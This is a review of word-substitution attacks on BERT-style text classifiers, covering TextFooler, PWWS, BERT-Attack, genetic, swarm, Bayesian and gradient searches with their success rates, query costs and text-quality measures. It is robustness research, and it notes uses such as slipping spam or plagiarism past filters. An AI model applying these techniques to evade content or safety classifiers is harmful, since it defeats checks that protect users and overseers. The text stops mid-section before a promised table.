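# Using a target model's outputs and internals to strengthen text attacks: success rate, query cost and realism of the text

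## What a text attack is, what the attacker can see, and how realism is measured

A text attack is a small rewording of an input that makes a language model give a wrong answer, although a human reader would still give the right one. The model under attack is called the target model. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which sort texts into a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative reviews, news topics, and toxic or harmless comments. Researchers use attacks to find out how easily a classifier can be fooled, and a spammer could use them to get past a filter.

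*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of an attack on a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pre-trained language model that Google released in 2018. The classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" is replaced with "Spotless", the classifier rates the sentence as negative with 100% confidence, though the praise is the same. TextFooler, an attack program that later work very often uses as a baseline, found this swap.

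Stated formally, the target model is a function f that assigns a class f(x) to a text x, and f(x) is correct to begin with. The attacker looks for a text x' such that

f(x') ≠ f(x), with Cᵢ(x, x') true for every constraint i, and Q(x') ≤ B.

Each constraint Cᵢ is a test that the altered text must pass. Q(x') is the number of inputs the attacker sends to the target while searching for x', and B is the query budget. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TextFooler, writes the constraint as a minimum similarity between x and x'. Some such test is essential because, without one, the attacker could replace a positive review with a negative one, and the model's new answer would be right. The constraints are meant to keep the correct label the same, but no program can check that directly.

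Even a short text can be reworded in a huge number of ways. TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms for each word, so a 20-word sentence has as many as 51²⁰ rewordings, roughly 10³⁴, before any filtering. An attacker needs some way to choose which words to replace and which substitutes to try, and the obvious way is to use the target's responses to earlier attempts.

### What the attacker can see

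*Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks into four levels by their access to the target model. The levels differ as follows for the sentence about the actor:

| Access level | Other names | What the attacker gets for "Perfect performance by the actor" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient access | white-box | positive 0.99, negative 0.01, and for each word a list of numbers showing how small changes in the word's internal representation would move those scores |
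| Score access | soft-label, score-based, sometimes grey-box | positive 0.99, negative 0.01 |
| Label-only access | hard-label, decision-based | positive |
| No queries | blind | nothing |

The difference between score access and label-only access matters most when an attempt fails. Suppose the attacker tries "Fine performance by the actor" and the positive score drops to 0.70 (an invented figure). An attacker who can see the score can keep the edit and change another word. With label-only access, the attacker sees "positive" both before and after the edit and cannot tell whether it helped. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) identifies this insensitivity to small edits as the main added difficulty of working from labels.

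Scores also let the attacker build a word importance ranking, which orders words by how much each affects the prediction. The attacker usually does this by deleting one word at a time and checking how the score changes, which takes at least one query per word. Jin and colleagues remark that selecting important words is trivial with gradients, because a single computation covers the whole sentence.

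An attacker with gradient access is no longer in a black-box setting, where the attacker cannot read the model's internals. Someone who holds the parameters can run a private copy of the model as often as they like, so limiting queries serves no purpose. Gradient access is still useful as an upper reference. Anyone who can compute gradients can also compute scores and labels, so the best possible attack with gradients is at least as strong as the best possible attack without them. A clumsy gradient method can still do worse than a good score-based one, because gradients describe tiny changes to lists of numbers, while the attacker has to swap whole words.

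At the other end, *Q-FAKER* (2025) defines a strict version of the no-query attack, in which the attacker sees no scores or labels, knows nothing about the training data, and gets one attempt per text. Such attackers usually train or borrow a substitute model and attack that, hoping that a text that fools the substitute will also fool the target.

An attacker's background knowledge is separate from the feedback it gets from the target. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) treats attacks that use knowledge of the training data as a separate type of black-box attack, and *Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks Using Target Information* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2021) tests an attacker who has some of the target's test sentences. Two "black-box" attacks can therefore assume quite different attackers.

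### Counting successes, edits and queries

Six public test sets recur in the experiments. Four are used to classify opinions as positive or negative: IMDB (film reviews averaging 215 words), Yelp (customer reviews averaging 152 words), and MR and SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews, mostly 20 words or fewer). The other two are used to classify text by topic. AG News has news items in four topics, averaging 43 words, and Yahoo has community forum questions in ten topics, averaging 151 words.

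Clean accuracy is the share of texts that the target classifies correctly before the attack. After-attack accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly once every successful attack counts as an error. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attack turns wrong:

success rate = (clean accuracy − after-attack accuracy) / clean accuracy

after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate)

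Hossam and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 91.44% for a classifier of Amazon reviews. An earlier attack called Explain2Attack cuts that accuracy to 2.51%, so its success rate is (91.44 − 2.51) / 91.44, or about 97.3%. Out of every 10,000 reviews, the classifier gets 9,144 right before the attack and 251 after it, which means the attack succeeds on 8,893.

Saxena defines the success rate as clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, without dividing by clean accuracy, which would turn the same result into 88.9%. The two formulas differ more when the target's clean accuracy is lower. TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to 11.5%, which is a success rate of 86.6% by the usual formula and 74.5% by Saxena's. Comparing success rates across papers requires checking which formula each one uses.

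Readers also need the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy before any attack, to interpret a success rate. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.5% success on Yahoo against Qwen2.5, a small language model that was prompted to classify the questions but not trained to do so. Its clean accuracy was only 23.7%. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) leaves generative models out of its benchmark because robustness figures mislead when a model is already poor at the task.

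The edit rate, which many papers call the perturbation rate, is the share of words changed. For a text of L words,

edit rate = (number of positions i where wᵢ ≠ wᵢ') / L.

Swapping "Perfect" for "Spotless" in a five-word sentence gives an edit rate of 20%, while one swap in an average IMDB review gives a rate under 0.5%. This means edit rates on long and short texts are not comparable. The formula is also not meaningful when an attack inserts words or rewrites the sentence, because word positions no longer line up.

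Averaging edit rates over successful attacks only can mislead, because an attack that succeeds only on the easiest texts will appear to need few edits. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, therefore exclude from their comparison of text quality any method whose success rate falls more than 20% below the others.

Papers differ in which queries they count. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, report the average number of queries needed to create one altered text. They exclude the queries used to train their attacker because, they argue, the training runs offline against cheap models. Guo and colleagues count every query, including those spent finding a starting point, and stop at a fixed budget of 50, 100 or 150 queries for a sentence from MR and 400 to 1,000 for a review from IMDB. Liang and colleagues allow 100 queries in their main experiments, whatever the length of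 the text. These limits are tight by older standards. Zang and colleagues cite a score-based attack from 2020 that averaged more than 2,000 queries per altered text.

### Measuring the realism of the text

An altered text is realistic if it is faithful (it keeps the original's meaning, and so its correct label) and natural (it reads as if a person wrote it). *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides the constraints that attacks impose into four kinds and illustrates them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

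- Meaning: "a winter's day" breaks it.
- Grammar: "Shall I compares thee" breaks it and leaves the sense intact.
- Overlap, a limit on how many characters may differ: "5umm3r's day", with more misspellings of the same sort, breaks it.
- Non-suspicion, the requirement that a reader should not notice any tampering: "Am I gonna compare thee" breaks it, since the grammar is passable but nobody in Shakespeare's time wrote "gonna".

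Which of these matter depends on the attacker's purpose. A student trying to slip a plagiarised essay past a checker needs good grammar, but people who share an illegal document know that someone has altered it and do not mind. Preserving the meaning also does not always preserve the correct label. If the task is to tell modern from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the label.

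Since an attack may test thousands of candidates, researchers enforce and report most of these constraints with automatic measures. For meaning, the standard tool is a sentence encoder, a model that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The similarity of two texts with embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which reaches 1 when the two lists point the same way. Jin and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder, as do many later papers. They found that average similarity falls almost in a straight line as the edit rate rises, with an r-squared of 0.94 across their classification experiments and 0.97 for entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They took this as a sign that both measures are useful. It can also mean that similarity adds little to a count of the changed words. The encoder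 is less sensitive still, they note, on texts under about 20 words, which is where a single word does the most to the sense.

TextFooler's similarity test can pass edits that change a sentence's meaning. Morris and colleagues print two of its edits to MR sentences, each of which changes one word, passed the test and counts as a success. In the first, "a passable date film" becomes "a presentable date film", and the prediction goes from negative to positive, although a reader would see the same faint praise. In the second, "always watchable yet hardly memorable" becomes "always watchable yet just memorable". The prediction changes in the same way, but this edit removes the criticism, so the new prediction is defensible.

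For fluency, the usual measure is perplexity, which comes from a language model, typically GPT-2. If the model gives each word wᵢ a probability p based on the words before it, then for n words

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 200 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely words. High values flag both strange and rare wording. Perplexity also doesn't take the original text into account, so a smooth sentence with the opposite meaning still has low perplexity.

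Lower perplexity also doesn't guarantee readable text. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it fully understood AG News items that had each been altered using at most 100 queries to BERT. The 2020 label-only attack from *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* produced texts with a perplexity of 678, and GPT-4o fully understood 9.7% of them. Guo and colleagues' own attack had less than half that perplexity, 293, but GPT-4o still fully understood only 15.5% of its texts. Without the same figure for unaltered news items, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the attacks and how much to GPT-4o being a strict judge.

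For grammar, researchers run a rule-based checker, usually the free program LanguageTool, on both versions and count the new errors. It flags "a grates, lanky flick". It has no rule for flagging "gargantuan character interaction", TextFooler's replacement for "great character interaction", even though no reviewer would write that. Morris and colleagues also point out that the checker has trouble parsing some sentences in MR because they are in lower case and already split into separate words and punctuation marks.

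People still have to judge some qualities of a text. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) uses software to measure perplexity and grammar, but asks human judges to rate how natural a text seems and to label it, which shows whether the original label still holds. The labelling task is the most direct check on faithfulness. To test non-suspicion, Morris and colleagues have judges sort a shuffled mix of real and altered sentences; 50% accuracy would mean the judges cannot tell them apart. They also warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people tend to say yes to any pair that shares most of its words. Their judges instead rate how well the changes preserve the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, and an altered text passes if its average is at least 4.

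### Two senses of realism, and three views

All of these measures concern the realism of the text, but papers also use "realistic" to describe the access they assume. Liang and colleagues call the label-only setting the "most restrictive and realistic scenario", meaning that a real attacker would probably see only labels. (A no-query attack is more restrictive.) The two senses are independent, so an attack that uses only labels could still produce gibberish.

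Hossam and colleagues, and more recently Chen and colleagues, argue that existing attacks fail to use valuable information in the target's responses, and that an attacker who learns from those responses can succeed more often with fewer queries. Guo and colleagues, like Liang and colleagues, argue that realistic attackers see only the target's labels and can make few queries. *SEP-Attack* (2026) and *Q-FAKER* argue for attacks that don't query the target at all. What deployed systems actually reveal is disputed. Morris and colleagues, who had human judges evaluate the output of two leading attacks, argue that most of the reported success comes from text whose meaning or grammar the attack has damaged, and that classifiers are fairly robust to word swaps that actually preserve both.

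## The case for using scores: how probabilities guide the choice of words

A text attack usually has to change several words before the target's prediction changes. When Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT, it changed 16.7% of the words in MR sentences and 6.1% in IMDB reviews, or roughly three words per sentence and 13 per review. An attacker who sees only labels gets the same answer after every edit except the last. Liang and colleagues, who favour label-only attacks, also report that changing one word is often not enough on long texts or against robust language models.

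When several words have to change, scores make the search much shorter. Suppose a 20-word sentence needs three replacements and each word has 50 possible substitutes. There are 1,140 ways to pick the three words and 125,000 ways to fill them, which makes more than 142 million altered sentences. With scores, the attacker can test words and substitutes separately. Twenty queries show which three words matter most, and 3 × 50 = 150 more show the best substitute for each, so the whole search takes about 170 queries. The shortcut works as long as edits that lower the score separately also lower it together, and the success rates of the attacks below suggest that they usually do. (Label-only attackers don't go through all 142 million sentences either. Many start from a heavily altered text that already fools the target and then undo changes.)

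### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler uses the target's scores twice, to rank the words and to choose their substitutes. It ranks them by deleting one at a time, and researchers call the resulting measure leave-one-out importance. Let F_Y(X) be the probability that the target gives to the correct label Y for the text X, and let X∖wᵢ be the text without its i-th word. If the predicted label is still Y after the deletion, the importance of the word is the fall in probability:

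Iᵢ = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ).

If the deletion changes the predicted label to another class Z, the rise in the probability of Z counts too:

Iᵢ = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖wᵢ)] + [F_Z(X∖wᵢ) − F_Z(X)].

The extra term can change which word ranks first, as an invented example shows. A classifier scores the headline "Striker signs record transfer deal" as sport 0.90, business 0.05 and world news 0.05. Without "transfer", the scores are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The label is still sport, so the importance of "transfer" is the fall in the sport score, 0.50. Without "striker", the scores are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The label changes to business, so the importance of "striker" is the fall in the sport score plus the rise in the business score, 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. "Striker" therefore ranks first, even though deleting "transfer" lowers the sport score more. With only two classes, the extra term doubles some of the values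 but never changes the order, because one probability rises by as much as the other falls.

TextFooler then removes stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, since replacing them tends to break the grammar. (Removing them before the ranking would give the same attack for fewer queries.) It takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. It fetches up to 50 synonyms from a set of word embeddings that other researchers had built for finding synonyms. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word.
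2. It drops candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and drops those that bring the sentence similarity below a threshold.
4. It sends the surviving versions to the target. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler keeps the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the version with the lowest probability for the correct label, provided this is an improvement, and goes on to the next word.

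The attack fails if TextFooler runs out of words. Step 3 is ambiguous because Jin and colleagues compare each version with the original text in their prose, but with the latest edited version in their pseudocode. Comparing with the latest version would let small losses of meaning add up over many edits.

The similarity test catches some bad substitutes. In the phrase "a south of the border melrose place", TextFooler replaced "place" with "spot" when it used the test and with "mise" when it didn't. The test also makes the attack harder. On MR, dropping it lowered the average number of queries from 166 to 131 and BERT's after-attack accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%.

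TextFooler's search is greedy, which means that it takes the best option at each step and never goes back. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data*, give the size of the space that such a search covers. If word i has |Cᵢ| options, including itself, a greedy search over n words covers at most

Σ|Cᵢ| − n + 1

texts, while the number of possible combinations is the product of all the |Cᵢ|. For 20 words with 50 synonyms each, that is 1,001 texts out of about 10³⁴. A greedy search is cheap for this reason, and for the same reason it can miss combinations that work.

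### Other ways to rank, propose and search

Several other well-known attacks also rely on scores but differ from TextFooler in how they rank words, find candidates or search. They include PWWS (2019), BAE (2020), *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) and the genetic attack (2018), which predates TextFooler. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) introduced particle swarm search to text attacks.

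| Attack | Ranking | Candidates | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | fall in score when the word is missing | neighbours in synonym embeddings | greedy |
| PWWS | fall in score when the word is blanked out, combined with the fall from its best synonym | synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database | greedy |
| BERT-Attack | fall in score when a mask hides the word | BERT's own predictions for that position | greedy |
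| BAE | much like TextFooler | BERT's predictions, as replacements or insertions | greedy |
| Genetic attack | none | embedding neighbours that a language model accepts in context | mixes and mutates a population of texts |
| Particle swarm | none | words with the same units of meaning in HowNet, another lexical database | moves a group of texts towards the best found so far |

PWWS ranks words most thoroughly. It tests every synonym of every word, finds the largest fall in probability for each word, and weights that fall by how much blanking out the word lowers the probability. A word therefore ranks high only if it matters to the target's prediction and has a synonym that lowers the probability. TextFooler can waste queries on an important word with no useful synonym.

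BERT-Attack is meant to find candidates that suit the sentence, using BERT's predictions, which depend on the surrounding words. TextFooler, by contrast, draws on the same synonyms for a word wherever it appears. Li and colleagues hide a word when they measure its importance but leave it visible when they use BERT to generate substitutes. In their example, "I like the cat", if "cat" were hidden, "dog" would be just as fluent but would change the meaning. Leaving the words visible also lets BERT propose candidates for every position in a single pass. BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, however, so in sentiment tasks Li and colleagues filter out antonyms with a dictionary.

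The genetic attack does not use a ranking. It creates a set of altered texts, favours those that score high for the wrong class, mixes their replacements, and makes further random changes until the prediction changes (Zhao, Ge and colleagues, 2021, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*). Two edits that have little effect separately can therefore end up in the same text.

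Particle swarm search also works on many texts at once. Zang and colleagues start with 60 copies of the text, each with one random replacement, and score each copy by the probability of the wrong label they want. The search records the best version that each copy has reached and the best that any copy has reached. In every round, a copy may take over words from its own best version, with a probability that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 over the run, and from the group's best version, with a probability that rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The copies thus explore separately at first and gather around the best text later. After that, a copy gets another random replacement with probability

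max(0, 1 − 2E/D),

where E is the number of changed words and D is the length of the text, so random changes stop once half the words differ. The search ends when a copy gets the wanted label, or after 20 rounds.

Zang and colleagues also tested search methods and candidate sources in combination, and found that the source made as much difference as the search method. Against BERT on SST-2, with WordNet synonyms, greedy search succeeded on 64.6% of sentences, genetic search on 78.4% and swarm search on 80.9%. Swarm search succeeded on 74.4% with embedding neighbours, 80.9% with WordNet and 91.2% with HowNet. HowNet offered about 11 substitutes per word on SST-2, against about three from each of the other sources, but some were only loosely related to the original word. For "pie", which has no synonym in WordNet, it offered "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Human judges agreed with the original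 label for only 72.0% of the successful texts that swarm search produced against BERT, compared with 90.0% of unaltered sentences.

### Counting the queries

For an attack like TextFooler, the number of queries for a text of n words is roughly

Q ≈ 1 + n + (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ),

with one query for the original text, n for the ranking, and cⱼ for the candidates tested at the j-th word, up to the m-th word, where the attack stops. The table below assumes 40 surviving candidates per word, three words to replace in a sentence and 12 in a review.

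| | 20-word sentence | 200-word review |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking | 20 | 200 |
| Candidates | 3 × 40 = 120 | 12 × 40 = 480 |
| Total | 141 | 681 |

Jin and colleagues measured higher averages against BERT, with 166 queries for MR sentences and 1,134 for IMDB reviews. Longer texts need fewer queries per word (about five on IMDB, against eight on MR) because the attack has to change a smaller share of their words. Under the 100-query limit that Liang and colleagues impose, TextFooler could rank the words of the 20-word sentence and still test candidates for about two of them. On the 200-word review, it would run out of queries halfway through the ranking.

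PWWS uses more queries because it tests every synonym before making any replacement. Zhao and colleagues ran it on four classifiers, and its average for each was between 2,974 and 3,009 queries on IMDB and between 298 and 307 on SST-2. Nearly all of these queries go to the ranking, which takes the same number however easy the target is to fool.

Population-based searches usually need even more queries, though the reported counts vary widely. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) measured 7,945 queries per IMDB review for the genetic attack and 81,351 for particle swarm search, both against BERT. For particle swarm search, Lee and colleagues measured 113,343 queries, but Zhao and colleagues measured only 5,246. Zhao and colleagues used a different set of synonyms and averaged only over texts on which all four attacks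 they compared had succeeded, which leaves out the hardest texts. The gap is large enough to suggest that the implementations also count or use queries differently.

The queries spent on ranking words mainly help the attack change fewer of them. When Jin and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random order and kept the share of changed words the same, BERT's after-attack accuracy on MR rose from 11.5% to 68.3%, so the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 20.6%. The effect looks much smaller when the attack can change any number of words. Maheshwary and colleagues tried random order on IMDB with PWWS's synonyms, and the attack still succeeded on 90.5% of reviews with 508 queries, against 97.5% and 1,584 queries for PWWS itself. But it changed 13.3% of the words, where PWWS changed 5.2%. An attacker who doesn't mind a heavily altered text could therefore skip the ranking. All these attacks,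 including those with random order, still used scores to choose the substitutes.

### Results from 2019 and 2020

Li and colleagues compared BERT-Attack, TextFooler and the genetic attack on BERT classifiers. The table gives success rates calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Test set | Attack | Success rate | Edit rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | TextFooler | 93.1% | 12.8% | 743 |
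| Yelp | BERT-Attack | 94.7% | 4.1% | 273 |
| Yelp | Genetic | 67.6% | 10.1% | 6,137 |
| IMDB | TextFooler | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| IMDB | BERT-Attack | 87.5% | 4.4% | 454 |
| IMDB | Genetic | 49.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| AG News | BERT-Attack | 88.7% | 15.4% | 213 |
| AG News | Genetic | 45.9% | 16.9% | 3,495 |

The genetic attack's IMDB figures come from only 50 reviews. BERT-Attack's success rate is only slightly higher than TextFooler's, but it changed far fewer words and needed 40% to 63% fewer queries. Since the two attacks rank words in nearly the same way, BERT-Attack needs fewer queries because its candidate replacements work sooner. Ranking therefore makes up a larger share of its queries. Yelp reviews in this test averaged 157 words, so ranking took over half of BERT-Attack's 273 queries but only about a fifth of TextFooler's 743.

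Both teams also asked people to judge the altered texts. Jin and colleagues' judges labelled MR sentences the same way before and after the attack 92% of the time, and entailment pairs 85% of the time. They rated the grammar of the altered MR sentences 4.01 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 4.22 for the originals. In Li and colleagues' study, people classified 91% of the original film reviews correctly and 85% of the altered ones. On MNLI, a set of entailment problems, their accuracy was 90% on the originals and 70% on the altered versions.

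Given that 20-point fall on MNLI, some of the attack's successes probably changed the right answer. In one published example, BERT classifies the relation between "Some rooms have balconies" and the claim that all of the rooms have them. When the attack changes "Some" to "Many", BERT's answer changes from "contradiction" to "neutral", which is a reasonable reading of the new sentence. Morris and colleagues later judged altered texts by stricter standards and found much more damage.

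### Cheaper rankings that still use scores

Maheshwary and colleagues tried to get a ranking as informative as PWWS's with fewer queries. They rank words by the product of two numbers. The first comes from a separate model, trained on a different dataset from the target's, which estimates how much attention to give each word when classifying a text, so it requires no queries to the target. The second, as in PWWS, is the largest fall in the target's score when a synonym replaces the word, but they test only a sample of the synonyms.

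To choose the sample, they group synonyms that change the sentence in similar ways. A hash function takes the embedding u of each version of the sentence and computes one bit for each of five random vectors r:

h(u) = 1 if r·u ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Similar sentences tend to get the same five bits and so fall into the same group. The attacker sends the target one randomly chosen version from each group, assuming the others would have a similar effect. If a word's 30 synonyms fall into four groups, scoring that word takes four queries instead of 30.

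Maheshwary and colleagues report that this cuts queries by 75% on average and lowers the success rate by less than two percentage points. The saving varied widely between the attacks they compared it with. Against BERT on IMDB, with the same candidates in each comparison, their method used 99% fewer queries than particle swarm search, 64% fewer than PWWS and 34% fewer than TextFooler. On MNLI, the saving over TextFooler was only 12%. TextFooler's ranking takes just one query per word, and sampling synonyms cannot go below that. The new attack also changed 7.5% of the words in IMDB reviews, compared with 5.2% for PWWS, which suggests that its ranking was somewhat less precise.

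Lee and colleagues avoid querying each word separately. They divide the text into blocks and delete a whole block at a time to see which blocks matter, so a 200-word review in blocks of 40 words needs five queries at this stage instead of 200. Within the blocks, they learn which words matter from the scores of the altered texts they have already tested. To do this they use Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to pick the next test. Their model predicts how closely the scores of two versions s and s' will agree:

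K(s, s') = σ² ∏ᵢ exp(−1[wᵢ ≠ wᵢ'] / βᵢ).

The term 1[wᵢ ≠ wᵢ'] is 1 if the two versions have different words at position i and 0 otherwise, and σ² sets the overall scale. Each difference therefore multiplies the expected agreement by exp(−1/βᵢ). This factor is 0.90 when βᵢ is 10, so changing the word hardly matters, and 0.14 when βᵢ is 0.5, so the word is important. The method re-estimates the βᵢ as results come in, so every query that tests a substitute also improves the ranking. It then tests the texts with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far. Once a text fools the target, the method searches for one that does so with fewer changes.

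Unlike the hashing method, this one improved on the greedy attacks on every measure. With TextFooler's candidates on AG News, it raised the success rate against BERT from 84.7% to 96.0%, lowered the edit rate from 24.9% to 18.9% and cut the queries from 346 to 154. It averaged 67 queries on MR, compared with TextFooler's 115, and 339 on IMDB, compared with 712. With WordNet synonyms on IMDB, it succeeded on 98.9% of reviews with 372 queries, compared with 96.3% and 557 queries for Maheshwary and colleagues' attack. However, it needs more computing time, because the work of fitting its model grows with the cube of the number of results. Lee and colleagues limit this by fitting the model to a selection of past results.

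Zhao and colleagues skip the word ranking for long texts because a long review has so many replaceable words. Instead, they try synonyms throughout the text and keep the three best versions at each step. They fooled BERT on every IMDB review they tried, with an average of 1,313 queries. On the short sentences of SST-2, where they do rank the words, they needed 403 queries, slightly more than particle swarm search needed in the same test.

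### Results on classifiers tested in 2025 and 2026

TextFooler still works on undefended classifiers. When Wang and Lin ran it on the full SST-2 test set in 2025, it cut BERT's accuracy from 91.5% to 6.6%, RoBERTa's from 93.8% to 7.8% and DeBERTa's from 95.2% to 8.6%. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later models of the same kind as BERT, and they were only slightly more accurate than BERT under attack. TextFooler did less well in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), where it cut the accuracy of one BERT classifier from 78.0% to 26.0%, a success rate of 66.7%. In the same test, A2T, which ranks words by gradients, succeeded on only 25.4% of texts. The two attacks also check similarity in different ways, so this doesn't show that scores are better than gradients for ranking.

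A newer form of genetic search, described by Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, picks words at random and uses the target's scores to choose among substitutes that fit the surrounding words. In its best case, the attack cut accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. But it changed nearly twice as many words as BAE and did not require substitutes to be the same part of speech or to pass a similarity test, so some of its advantage comes from looser rules.

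Attacks need the fewest queries on entailment, where the texts are short. Chen and colleagues still rank words by leave-one-out importance, but they train a model to propose substitutes, rewarding it for lowering the target's score and for keeping the sentence similar. Their attack cuts BERT's accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text, not counting the training. In 2020, BERT-Attack needed 16 to 24 queries when it altered the shorter sentence of each pair, and it left accuracy at 7% to 8%, so success has improved more since then than query counts have. Some of the new edits are easy to spot. In one example, the attack replaces the full stop after "those people" with the letter g, giving "those peopleg", and BERT's prediction changes from entailment to neutral.

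All of these targets are small classifiers, and the attacks depend on seeing their scores change after each edit. Wang and Lin cite experiments from 2024 in which extremely overconfident classifiers were harder to attack because their probabilities barely moved. For example, deleting a word might lower the probability of "positive" from 0.982 to 0.881. If the same classifier exaggerated its confidence by multiplying its internal scores by ten, its predicted labels would stay the same, but the fall would shrink to about 0.000000002, and an attacker who sees probabilities rounded to a few decimal places would see no change. The word swaps that fool this classifier would still exist, and the researchers call the apparent protection an "illusion of robustness".

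## Gradients and other internal signals: the most an attacker could know

A classifier computes an internal score, called a logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. An attacker who can read the model's parameters can use the logits directly, so an overconfident classifier isn't protected by having probabilities that barely change. The attacker can also compute gradients, which show how the model's output would respond to small changes in its input.

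### Estimating every swap at once

A language model turns each word into an embedding before it does anything else. Let e_old be the embedding of a word in the text, e_new that of a possible replacement, and L the loss, which here is −log of the probability that the target gives to the correct label. The attacker wants L to rise. The gradient ∇L at the word's position lists how fast L changes as each number in the embedding grows, so the estimated effect of the swap is

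ΔL ≈ (e_new − e_old)·∇L.

An attacker can use the same gradient to estimate the effect of every replacement word at a given position. One forward pass through the model (an ordinary prediction) and one backward pass (which works back from the loss to the input) give the gradients for all positions, and the attacker then calculates the estimates by multiplication. For a 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 30,000 words, this gives estimates for 600,000 swaps, each of which would require a separate query from a score-based attacker.

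In an invented example, a classifier gives "Perfect performance by the actor" a 60% probability of being positive. Each word's embedding has only two numbers. The embedding of "Perfect" is (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient at that point is (0.5, −0.2).

| Replacement | Embedding | Difference from "Perfect" | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | (1.1, 0.4) | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.07 | 0.06 |
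| Spotless | (1.4, 0.3) | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Absolute | (2.2, 0.1) | (1.2, −0.4) | 0.68 | −0.12 |

For "Spotless", the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 + (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.24. The actual change is smaller because the slope of the loss changes between the two embeddings. In this example, it equals the estimate minus half the squared distance between them, which for "Spotless" is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14. The correction hardly matters for "Flawless", but for "Absolute" it is larger than the estimate. An attacker who trusted the estimates would choose "Absolute" and raise the probability of "positive" from 60% to 68%, while "Spotless" would have lowered it to 52%.

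With real embeddings, too, the error tends to grow with the square of the distance. Words don't lie arbitrarily close together, so every swap moves the embedding at least some minimum distance. The estimates also treat each swap separately, although one edit can change the effect of the next.

### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses gradients to estimate which letter change will most affect a classifier that reads news items letter by letter. It makes that change, recomputes the gradient for the altered text and repeats, keeping the ten most promising versions at each step. In one item, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from world news with 57% confidence to science and technology with 95%. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, HotFlip fooled the classifier on more than 90% of items, even when a success required 90% confidence in the wrong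 class. People could still classify the altered items, with median accuracy falling only from 87.5% to 85.7%. The black-box attack in the same test changed letters at random, so the comparison doesn't show whether gradients are better than scores.

HotFlip was less successful at swapping whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and were the same part of speech, and they left stop words unchanged. Under these limits, HotFlip succeeded with one or two swaps on only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

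Looser rules raise the success rate, but estimating a swap's effect from the gradient is evidently still much less reliable than testing the swap. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) gave HotFlip 50 candidates per word and let it change a quarter of the words. HotFlip succeeded on 56.1% of SST-2 sentences against BERT and 23.3% against RoBERTa. A greedy search that measured score changes for the same candidates succeeded on 87.8% and 91.1%.

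### Using gradients only to rank words

A more cautious attacker can use gradients to decide which words to replace and then test the substitutes properly. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, do this in A2T, an attack they built to produce training examples quickly. They measure the importance of the word xᵢ, with embedding eᵢ, by adding up the absolute values in its gradient:

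I(xᵢ) = ‖∇L at eᵢ‖₁.

Ranking words by gradient replaces the leave-one-out ranking, which needs a separate prediction for every word. When Yoo and Qi made only this change to TextFooler, the time to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

Speed is the main benefit. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared several rankings with the same constraints and candidates. The table gives some of their success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. SNLI is a set of entailment problems.

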